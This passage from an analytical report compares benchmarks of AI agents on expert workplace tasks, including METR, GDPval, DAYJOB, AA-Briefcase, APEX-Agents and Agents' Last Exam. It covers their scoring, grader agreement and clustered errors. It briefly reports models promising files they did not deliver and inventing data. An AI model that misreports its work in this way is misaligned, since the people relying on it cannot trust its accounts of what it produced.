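log-odds = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

This gives a success rate of 65% on half-hour tasks and 57% on eight-hour ones. Making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by less than seven percentage points. In METR's version of the formula, k would be about 0.12 instead of 0.84.

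A time horizon isn't very useful when the curve is this flat. If k stayed at 0.12 and an agent improved only by lengthening its 50% horizon, it would need a horizon of about a million hours, or more than 500 working years, to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks. The success rate at a given task length is a more useful measure. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study's formula for these models implies that one released in August 2025 would succeed on about 66% of eight-hour tasks.

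The curve rose by about the same amount at every task length. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide". They contrast it with a "crashing wave", in which models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. A steep curve like METR's could surprise a worker, but if the curve were flat, the models would already have been doing a good part of the work acceptably for years.

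In the spring 2026 version, Mertens and colleagues had about 17,000 ratings, fewer than in July, and found a slightly steeper slope of −0.31. They estimated that models succeeded on about 50% of three-to-four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and 65% in the third quarter of 2025, while the July formula gives about 57% and 69%. Their projection for most tasks changed from 80–95% success by 2029 in the spring version to 88–97% by 2030 in the July version. Occupations also differed more in spring, when the slopes for individual groups were as steep as −0.93, compared with no steeper than −0.39 in July.

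The models in the study had a 57% success rate on eight-hour tasks, but they received all the information they needed. In practice, that information may be incomplete or hard to bring together, so the result doesn't mean that models could take over 57% of such tasks at work. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens warning against this reading.

### Why the slopes disagree

Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's results and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as in their own results. METR's average for individual agents is steeper still, at about −2 in the same units. The −1.08 slope may be flatter partly because it comes from a single curve for many models, and mixing weak models with strong ones tends to flatten the curve.

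But such mixing doesn't explain why the MIT curve is so flat. Mertens and colleagues also fitted each of their models separately, and with few exceptions the curves were no steeper. The very short tasks, which METR's suite has and O*NET doesn't, don't explain much of the difference between the two curves either. Without them, the slope in METR's data is −0.99.

Raising the pass mark doesn't make the curve steeper. The slope is −0.26 for answers of at least average quality and −0.21 for superior ones. If the curve were flat because the first pass mark was too low, a stricter one should steepen it, since long work offers more opportunities to fall short. But all three pass marks depend on one person reading a short text. METR's tasks have automatic checks, so code that doesn't work fails even if it looks fine. A rater can approve an answer with a hidden flaw, and the study can't rule out that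 long tasks produce more of these flaws, which would make the curve too flat at every pass mark.

Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve too. If a rater thinks a two-hour task would take 20 hours, its success rate raises the average for long tasks, and the opposite mistake lowers the average for short ones. If everyone overestimated by the same factor, the curve would move sideways and keep its slope. Mertens and colleagues simulated errors that vary between tasks and found that estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which they consider implausible.

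This simulation probably overstates how large the errors would need to be to explain the gap. It adds errors to the lengths the raters reported, as if those were correct. But if the reports already contain large errors, the true lengths vary less than the reported ones, and a smaller error is enough. About a tenth of the reported lengths are half an hour or less, and a tenth are 25 hours or more. A rough calculation from this spread suggests that a typical error of a factor of about two and a half would be enough. About three quarters of the variation in the reported lengths would then have to be error, which is a lot, so mistaken estimates may explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it.

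The most convincing explanation is the form of the work. The field matters less, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29, almost the same as the overall slope. An assignment in the MIT study fits into 150 words and its answer into 700. The model doesn't open files, run anything or deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. A manager might need 20 hours to produce a staffing plan because they have to collect figures and talk to people, but the assignment supplies the figures and doesn't require the conversations. The remaining work needn't be much longer or more complicated than a two-hour task.

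The curve suggests the same thing. A model that succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks would get sixteen independent ones right only about once in a thousand days, yet it succeeds on 57% of eight-hour tasks. So an eight-hour task isn't a series of sixteen steps that are each as risky as a half-hour task, even though it takes people sixteen times as long.

When METR compared time horizons across fields, it excluded from its main analysis any test where most models' log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 per doubling of task length, because a time horizon means little when success depends so weakly on length. The MIT slope is about 0.08 per doubling, well below that cutoff. So the MIT curve is useful for judging how often a model's written answer to a self-contained request is acceptable. For a day spent on one connected piece of work, METR's steeper curve is the better guide, as are the long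 time horizons it implies a system would need.

### Any attempt and every attempt

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks could fail one attempt in five on every task, or it could fail every attempt on a fifth of the tasks and never fail on the rest. Its average success rate, and therefore its time horizon, would be the same in both cases. An employer would quickly notice the difference, because trying again helps only in the first case.

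If an agent has a chance p of succeeding at a task and makes n independent attempts, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^n

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the chance that it succeeds in all eight is only 17%. Benchmark designers often call the first measure pass@n and the second pass^n. Pass@n shows what an agent can do at its best, which matters in practice only if someone can recognise the good attempt. Pass^n shows whether a user can rely on the agent for the same job every time.

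In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) measured both. They had eight agents each attempt 480 tasks eight times. The tasks came from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and experts estimated that they would take 1.8 hours on average. Only strict passes counted as successes. The table shows the four agents with the highest scores on a single attempt, all built on models from late 2025.

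| Model | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

In eight attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Flash never succeeded on 63% of tasks, always succeeded on 13%, and had mixed results on 23%. If its chance of success had been 24% on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 89% of them and every time on practically none. More attempts would probably have changed these results little, since the eighth added at most one percentage point to any agent's score.

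Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same score on a single attempt, and with either model, most drafts sent off unread would be wrong. Over repeated attempts, Gemini 3 Pro completed more of the tasks at least once, so it would suit someone who can check eight drafts and pick the best. Claude Opus 4.5 completed more of them every time, so it would be better for someone who needs the same job done correctly every time, although it managed this on fewer than one task in ten.

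METR's results show the same clustering. Zhao cites an analysis in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under the logistic curve with k at 0.84, it would be about seven times shorter if tasks of the same length were all equally hard for the agent and its runs were independent.

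Because of this clustering, an agent with a modest average success rate may still be dependable on certain jobs, and an employer can find out which ones by having it repeat each job several times. But this works only for jobs that recur in much the same form. Nobody knows in advance whether a new eight-hour task is one the agent always gets right or one it never does.

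## Do experts rate a model's deliverable as highly as a colleague's?

GDPval, OpenAI's collection of workplace tasks, tests whether experts rate a model's work as highly as a professional's. In September 2025, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Both figures compare the model's work with a professional's, so they aren't success rates.

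*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, these are the occupations that consist mainly of computer work and whose workers earn the most in total. They include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges, and workers in all 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

The people who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and based each task on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and people reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 scores come from this public set.

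Experts reported that the GDPval tasks take them about seven hours on average, and reviewers checked those reports. But a few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise the average. The median is five hours in the public set and four in the full set, where only about a quarter of the tasks take eight hours or more. A typical task is therefore closer to half a day's work than to a full day's. This matters because the models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

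### From a request to a score

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' slides on *GDPval* for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, include a complete example. The model is asked to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a house there, and the concierges manage the reservations. They need a PDF that explains, with screenshots, how to enter a reservation. It should look professional and work both in print and on screen. The request comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

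An expert in the same occupation receives two unlabelled PDFs, one from the model and one from the professional, along with the request and the two Word documents. Ranking the PDFs and explaining the choice in writing takes the expert more than an hour on average. For the 2025 results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model's score is based on nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all.

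The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. An expert who recognised a model's style might have judged its work more harshly or more generously than an unknown colleague's.

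If W, T and L are the shares of comparisons that the model wins, ties and loses, the usual headline score is:

wins plus ties = W + T = 1 − L

The slides put parity at 50% on this measure, which is too low if there are any ties. Suppose two equally good accountants do the same tasks, and graders call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each accountant wins 40% and loses 40%, so each scores 60% on wins plus ties. A model that scored 50% with the same share of ties would win 30% of the comparisons and lose 50%. Parity requires equal wins and losses, which means a score of (1 + T)/2, where T is the share of ties.

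OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* lists clear wins as well as the combined score for wins and ties. The ties and losses below were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

Both versions of GPT-5.2 win more often than they lose, so they are past parity on these tasks by any reasonable count. The headline score rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, but ties account for almost 18 of those points, so the score overstates the increase in wins. Experts may have found it harder to choose as the models' work improved, or they may have used the tie option differently.

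A model can pass parity with professionals and still be unreliable. With no ties, a model that is slightly better than the professional on half its tasks and slightly worse on the rest would score 50%. So would a model that does excellent work half the time and terrible work the other half, but only the first would be safe to employ. A win also proves little if the professional's version was poor.

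The comparison can also be too demanding. If graders had to pick a winner every time, a colleague exactly as good as the professional would score 50%, even if all their work was usable. A model could therefore be reliable enough for an employer while scoring far below 95% on GDPval.

### How the best score rose

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. OpenAI's own test ranked a competitor first, which is some reassurance that the company didn't design the test to favour its models. The strongest models were close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

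GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025. The ICLR slides give a top score of roughly 74%, which matches the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, reports 83.0%. Some of that gain may come from reasoning effort, which OpenAI set higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. The 2025 paper had found that more reasoning effort improved the scores of GPT-5 and o3.

The 84.9% for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scores only 82.3%, although OpenAI presents it as the stronger option for difficult work. A gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

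OpenAI says "expert human judges" scored GPT-5.2. It doesn't say who scored GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it's less certain that all the scores in the series, from 47.6% to 84.9%, measure the same thing.

OpenAI then stopped featuring the measure. *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports a machine-graded version of GDPval instead of wins plus ties, and the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval score. The 84.9% therefore describes an April 2026 model that OpenAI has since replaced more than once.

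### How far the graders agree

Two experts who grade the same deliverable often disagree. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number, with 1 for a model win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a win and a tie as half agreement, and a win and a loss as none. The experts' agreement averaged 70.8%, only about 21 points above the 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins to choose a winner.

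Disagreement between experts also pushes scores towards 50%. If one deliverable were always truly better, with no ties, and each expert independently picked the wrong one 18% of the time, two experts would agree about 70% of the time, close to the measured figure. A model whose work was better on every task would then score only 82%. Real graders are probably more accurate when the difference is large. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the paper, had a win rate of 12.5%, but it would have won at least 18% of the time if experts made errors at that rate regardless of the gap. Still, grading errors will account for some of a good model's losses and some of its wins.

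OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, which is much cheaper than an expert. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, which Patwardhan and colleagues point out is only five points below the agreement between experts. Coin-tossing would give 50%, so the grader is about 16 points above chance and the experts are about 21. The grader therefore achieves roughly three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

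The automated grader agreed less well with the experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier research in which language models favoured their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it could run only Python or handled sound poorly. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

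### Scores that come only from machines

The machine-graded version on OpenAI's July page is GDPval-AA, which the company Artificial Analysis runs. It uses the same 220 public tasks, so the two are easy to mix up. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, each model works in the company's own harness, with a command line and web access, and blind comparisons of the results produce Elo ratings. In Elo, a system from chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

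*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that in the first version of GDPval-AA, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged two models' outputs against each other. These comparisons did not include professionals' work. A wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, describes a June 2026 revision that replaced the single judge with a panel of three models and set the scale so that the human experts' work scores about 1,000.

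For ratings R_A and R_B, the standard Elo formula predicts that A's average score against B, counting a tie as half a win, will be:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in July, has a rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, so Sol should score about 81% against GPT-5.5. That comparison between models is useful, but converting the ratings into a comparison with people is riskier. If the human work really is at 1,000, GPT-5.5 should score about 94% against it and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 962, about 45%. OpenAI's April figures for wins plus ties against professionals were 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 67.3% for Gemini. The machine-graded version therefore puts GPT-5.5 higher against professionals than OpenAI's figures do, and Gemini much lower.

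This shows that a GDPval-AA rating can't replace an expert's verdict, but not which measure is wrong, because the harnesses differ as well as the judges. The ratings also aren't comparable between versions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 fixes the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600.

### Why the models lost

In the 2025 results, the most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest factual and numerical mistakes, but every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

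More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long general prompt that told the model to turn every page into an image and look at it before submitting. The agent then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares disappeared. But 64% of the PowerPoint files still had glaring errors, which suggests that the model inspects slides more reliably than it fixes them. The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

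A model's deliverable can lose to a professional's because it is slightly dull or because it gives dangerous advice. To find out how bad GPT-5's losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the same occupations to rate deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or worse. This includes the roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. The remaining 48% or so rated the model's work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

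By these figures, roughly 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use (29% of the 61% or so of comparisons it lost). Perhaps four in five were therefore usable in some sense, about twice the headline score of 39%. About 2% of all its deliverables would have been catastrophic, or roughly one every ten weeks at one task per working day. The average score doesn't measure how much harm such a failure would do.

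If GPT-5.5's losses had the same mix of severity as the older model's, only about 4% of its deliverables would be unfit for use, putting its success rate just above 95%. This is probably the reading of GDPval that best supports the view that AI can already do an expert's day of work. But it uses an old model's failures to predict a new one's, and it sets a low bar. Patwardhan and colleagues' examples of "bad" work are incoherent or completely irrelevant answers, so a report that needed an hour of corrections could easily count as acceptable. When Epoch AI judged models' work by the standards for its own staff, it would have sent back almost all of it.

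### How much of the work is in the prompt?

In GDPval, an expert decides what a task requires before the model starts. In the golf club example, the concierge who wrote the task knew how reservations work, listed the steps and took the screenshots. The model had to turn this material into a clear and attractive document. That is real work, but a new concierge without the two Word files would also have had to spend part of the day learning the booking system and asking colleagues about it.

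It's also unclear whether the hours that experts reported include such preparation. If they do, they overstate how much work the model did, much as in the MIT study, where the assignments supplied figures that a manager would have had to collect.

There is decent evidence that the instructions were realistic. The experts who graded the public tasks considered 89% of the instructions well specified, with the clarity and detail they would expect at work, and only about 3% too detailed. Managers do write careful briefs, and an assistant who turns a good brief into a good document is doing the job. But a realistic brief can still contain a lot of an expert's thinking. Many professionals have to write the brief themselves before doing the work, so handing over a finished brief saves them only the work that follows it.

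Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much GPT-5 depended on the brief by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse when experts graded the new deliverables, and it had particular trouble working out the missing context.

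The experiment supports the objection, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. It used an earlier version of the public set, so its win rates don't match the main results. It also tested only GPT-5, and newer models may handle gaps in the prompt better. People would probably do worse with the short prompts too, and without their results we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the model. Nobody could reliably guess some of the removed details, such as the expected format.

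GDPval also excludes, by design, tasks that depend on a lot of tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the collection an initial cut of knowledge work. The public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 work tasks that O*NET lists for the chosen occupations, or about 14%. Each GDPval task is a single request with a single delivery, so GPT-5 could not ask where the figures were when it received a shortened prompt, as a person at work could have.

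## What happens when the request is brief and the files are many?

DAYJOB leaves more of the thinking to the agent than GDPval does. A GDPval request averages 337 words and comes with about one file, because an expert has already worked out what the job involves. Finley and colleagues, who built DAYJOB at the data company Surge AI, wanted requests like the ones coworkers send each other. Requests average 49 words in the 50 healthcare tasks and 81 words in the 50 finance tasks that the company has published (it provides the other 30 on request). The shortest healthcare request asks only for a short document about a case for the next M&M, a morbidity and mortality conference where doctors review cases that went badly. The agent has to work out from the files what the case was, who will read the document and what belongs in it.

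Each task has about 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance, and some are deliberately irrelevant. A patient's chart in one nursing task includes maintenance and fire-drill records. Other files contradict each other. In a task about a business expansion plan, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. That message is in the folder only as a screenshot, so the agent has to open the image, read it and realise that it overrides the memo.

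The typical rubric has about 50 criteria. Most check a fact or a figure, but some prohibit a particular plausible mistake, such as inventing results for medical tests that nobody performed. These prohibitions make up 16% of the criteria in healthcare and 8% in finance. They stop an agent from passing by reporting everything that looks odd.

Claude Opus 4.8, running as a separate agent, then grades the work. It opens the delivered files, recalculates figures where necessary and gives a verdict on every criterion. Only a strict pass counts, and the grader is instructed not to accept the first agent's description of a file as evidence of what the file contains.

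### The price in cents

For example, the request in the task about the new client's fund reports is 80 words long and comes with 13 files. These include the firm's rules on which price source to prefer, a list of approved brokers, five files of prices and exchange rates, three reports from the accounting system and two emails.

A careful reader would start by checking the price of each holding against the rules, which turns up two exceptions. In one, the firm priced a Saudi government bond using BVAL, a valuation service, although ICE, the required source, had supplied a current price. Together the two exceptions understate the fund's value by $132,000.

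The much larger error, of $25.7 million, is a share price in cents that the firm entered as rand. Somebody typed in ten share prices by hand from images of Bloomberg screens attached to one of the emails. For a company called Nerovexa, the table in the email gives the currency as ZAR, the code for South African rand, but the screen shows ZAr, which means cents. The price is 261.2 in both places, so the lower-case letter in the image is the only evidence of the mistake.

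Another holding in the folder, Dravena, recently had a stock split, which changed both the number of shares and the price of each one. The new figures are correct but can look wrong next to the old ones, and an agent that calls them an error fails the task.

Besides identifying the wrong price, the memo has to explain that people were typing in prices by hand because nobody had assigned the automatic share-price schedule to the new portfolio. Otherwise the same kind of mistake could happen again next month. The memo also has to recommend holding the reports until somebody corrects the Nerovexa position.

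GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found both exceptions to the pricing rules and recommended holding the reports, but it didn't question the Nerovexa price. It wrote in its memo that it had found no other reason to hold them. A manager who relied on the memo would fix the $132,000 problem and then send out reports with an error almost 200 times as large.

This request at least asks whether anything is wrong, which gives the agent a reason to look. Other DAYJOB requests give no such hint. One asks for a comparison of the annual costs of processing cheques in-house and outsourcing the work. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments, such as salaries and taxes, as printed cheques, so it used a 2025 total of 2,838 cheques instead of 138. It recommended outsourcing, which costs more at the true volume.

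Another request was for advice on whether a furniture retailer should expand and how it should finance the expansion. xAI's Grok 4.6 recommended opening one new store, financed by debt, and calculated that the company would stay within its lender's limit. But the forecasts it used for five existing stores added returned goods to sales instead of subtracting them. With the signs corrected, the company would break the limit. In both cases, the agent built a consistent analysis on a wrong number, so somebody who checked only the later arithmetic would find no error.

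### How often the models pass

Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and gave each one five attempts at every task. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest strict pass rate in both fields, with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median configuration passed 0.6% of attempts in healthcare and 2.5% in finance, and ten of the 30 never passed a healthcare task.

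A newer model may already have overtaken Opus 5.5 in finance. In November, Finley and colleagues' company listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon as leading in "Finance", a label that probably refers to this test.

The scores are much higher when an attempt has to meet only 90% of the criteria. Opus 5.5 then passes 62.4% of attempts in healthcare and 58.3% in finance, and the median configuration passes 6.4% and 10.4%. The share of work that an employer could use without edits might be anywhere between these scores and the ones that require every criterion, or outside that range, because a trivial criterion counts as much as a decisive one. Even 62.4% is far below the 95% reliability in the working definition of an expert-level day.

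### Mistakes come in clusters

A short calculation shows that the agent does not usually make just one or two small slips, despite the large gap between the strict and relaxed scores.

Suppose that Opus 5.5 has the same chance q of meeting each criterion and that missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another. The average healthcare rubric has 55.7 criteria. To get the strict score, we then need:

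q^55.7 = 0.247, so q ≈ 0.975

On a rubric with 56 criteria, an agent that meets each criterion 97.5% of the time would miss about 1.4 per attempt. It would fall below the 90% mark only if it missed at least six, which would happen in about three attempts out of 1,000, so its pass rate at that mark would be above 99%. The table compares the actual scores with this prediction, and does the same for finance, where the average rubric has 66.1 criteria and q is about 0.979.

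| What counts as a pass | Healthcare, actual | Healthcare, if errors were independent | Finance, actual | Finance, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 24.7% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | about 60% | 32.9% | about 58% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | over 99% | 58.3% | over 99% |

The errors must therefore cluster in certain attempts. In healthcare, Opus 5.5 meets every criterion in about a quarter of attempts and misses exactly one in 13%, but it misses more than a tenth of the rubric in 38%. Accounting for differences in rubric length changes the predicted figures slightly, but not nearly enough to match the observed ones.

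The clustering has two plausible causes. A single mistake can break several criteria at once. For example, an agent that overlooks the cents in the fund task can't say how large the overstatement is or make the hold depend on correcting it. Some tasks may also be harder than others, so that the agent does badly on most of their criteria for unrelated reasons. We can't tell from the pass rates how much each cause contributes. Comparing the five attempts at each task would help, since a hard task should go badly nearly every time, while a single mistake might happen in only one or two attempts.

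Clustered errors raise the strict score. Opus 5.5 meets at most about 95% of healthcare criteria on average, and that assumes every attempt below the 90% mark only just missed it. An agent with that average and independent errors would produce a flawless deliverable only about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for Opus 5.5. Most of that agent's other deliverables would be nearly right, but more than a third of Opus 5.5's have substantial gaps.

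### Other tests with full folders

DAYJOB combines short requests, many files and a very strict pass mark, so its scores don't show which of these causes the most trouble. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) has some evidence about the files. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects with nearly 2,000 source files. The projects' exports contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.

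For each criterion, Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files an agent would have to read to meet it. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Having many files seems to make the work harder, although a criterion that requires five files probably also requires more reasoning than one that requires none. But these models failed almost half of the criteria that required no files, so the number of files can't be the main reason they rarely get everything right.

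Full passes were rare. When the test came out in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three out of 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Newer models are better, but it's hard to say by how much. In the early December copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1,811, which combines the share of criteria a model meets with comparisons of models' analysis and presentation. This rating ranks the models but doesn't show how many deliverables are right in every respect.

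Each AA-Briefcase project is set over several weeks, but the agent attempts each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its own earlier work, according to Artificial Analysis. For tasks set in later weeks, it may receive versions of the earlier deliverables that are the same for every model. A bad forecast in week one therefore can't ruin the agent's budget in week four, though it could for a real analyst.

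To create the files in APEX-Agents, the benchmark discussed earlier, Vidgen and colleagues had teams of experts act out projects. The experts took roles such as partner and analyst, and one played the customer. Over five to ten days, they exchanged emails, did research and produced deliverables. This left an average of 166 files in each of the 33 projects, and the experts then wrote tasks that an agent could do using those files.

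The tasks are much smaller than a day's work. One is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message. The average rubric has about four criteria, all essential, so a strict pass is closer to getting an answer right than to completing a report. The best score at launch was 24.0%, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reports 49.6% for its successor.

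The launch scores show the same clustering as DAYJOB's. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average. If its errors had been independent, it would have met all the criteria of a four-criterion task only about 2% of the time, but its actual pass rate was 24.0%. Part of this gap arises because some tasks have just one criterion.

Agents' Last Exam has the longest tasks, at least measured by how long the original projects took. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked experts to submit projects that had already taken them days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields, from architecture to brain imaging, and many involve specialist software. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. For example, an agent might have to rebuild an existing computer game so that its maps, characters and events match the original. A request to "design an RPG game with monsters"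 wouldn't qualify, because there would be nothing to compare the result with.

This makes the scores more dependable than an AI judge's opinion would, but it also limits what the test can cover, because it suits a routed circuit board better than advice to a client. The experts and reviewers also specify the expected deliverable and the software before a task enters the collection, so the agent has less to work out than in DAYJOB.

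Sun and colleagues sorted the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Clumsy execution was seldom the cause. The agent often wrote a makeshift script instead of using the software a specialist would use. The worst mistakes in DAYJOB also came from misreading the situation, even though its files are mostly ordinary PDFs and spreadsheets.

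In the original paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall pass rate, at 24.0%. On the hardest group of 38 tasks, no combination of model and harness passed more than one. In the November 2026 copy of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%.

Some of the increase comes from a change in the tasks. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the previous set of 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2%. On the current set of 122, they pass 43.4% and 42.6%, so the new set appears easier, by about five points for Opus 5.5 and eight for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by three tasks.

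| Test | Time a person would need | Grading | Best full-pass rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB | 13.6 h (healthcare) and 16.6 h (finance) on average, estimated | AI judge, every criterion | 24.7% and 23.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) | September 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | no figure per task | AI judges, every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5) | June 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 h on average, estimated | AI judge, every criterion | 49.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 2026 |
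| Agents' Last Exam | days or weeks for the original projects | mostly programs that compare files with a reference | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | November 2026 |

A score twice as high on one test doesn't mean AI is twice as good at that kind of work, because the tests differ in how many criteria a task must meet. An APEX-Agents task has about four and a DAYJOB task more than fifty, and missing any one fails the task. If an agent met each criterion 97.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass 90% of four-criterion tasks but only a quarter of DAYJOB's healthcare tasks.

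The agents' time limits don't measure the length of the work either. The limit is six hours in DAYJOB, five in Agents' Last Exam and, by default, eight in SemiAnalysis's GDPx.

### Did experts take the same test?

Measuring how far an AI system is from an expert would require giving experts the same request and files, then grading their work with the same rubric. APEX-Agents comes closest to this. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch, to check that the tasks were possible, the rubrics fair and the time estimates accurate. This revealed minor faults in 10% of the tasks. But the paper reports the experts' times and no pass rate to compare with the agents' scores.

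Finley and colleagues report no expert pass rate for DAYJOB, and the accounts of AA-Briefcase and Agents' Last Exam don't compare the agents with experts who attempted the same tasks. The experts who contributed to Agents' Last Exam completed their own projects, so the work can be done, but that doesn't show how often another expert would match the reference within the same limits.

Even a professional might score well below 100% on DAYJOB, because a rubric with more than fifty criteria is demanding for anyone. A professional who met each healthcare criterion 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about a third of the tasks, and one who managed 99% would pass 57%. People's errors probably cluster, which would change these figures. A doctor might also leave out something that the doctor who wrote the rubric considers essential. So we can't tell from a score of 24.7% whether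 Opus 5.5 is far behind a typical professional or fairly close.

The individual failures are more informative. Leaving a $25.7 million error in a new client's first report is a serious mistake for any fund accountant, whatever the average accountant would score on the full rubric. But Surge AI selected these cases for publication, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

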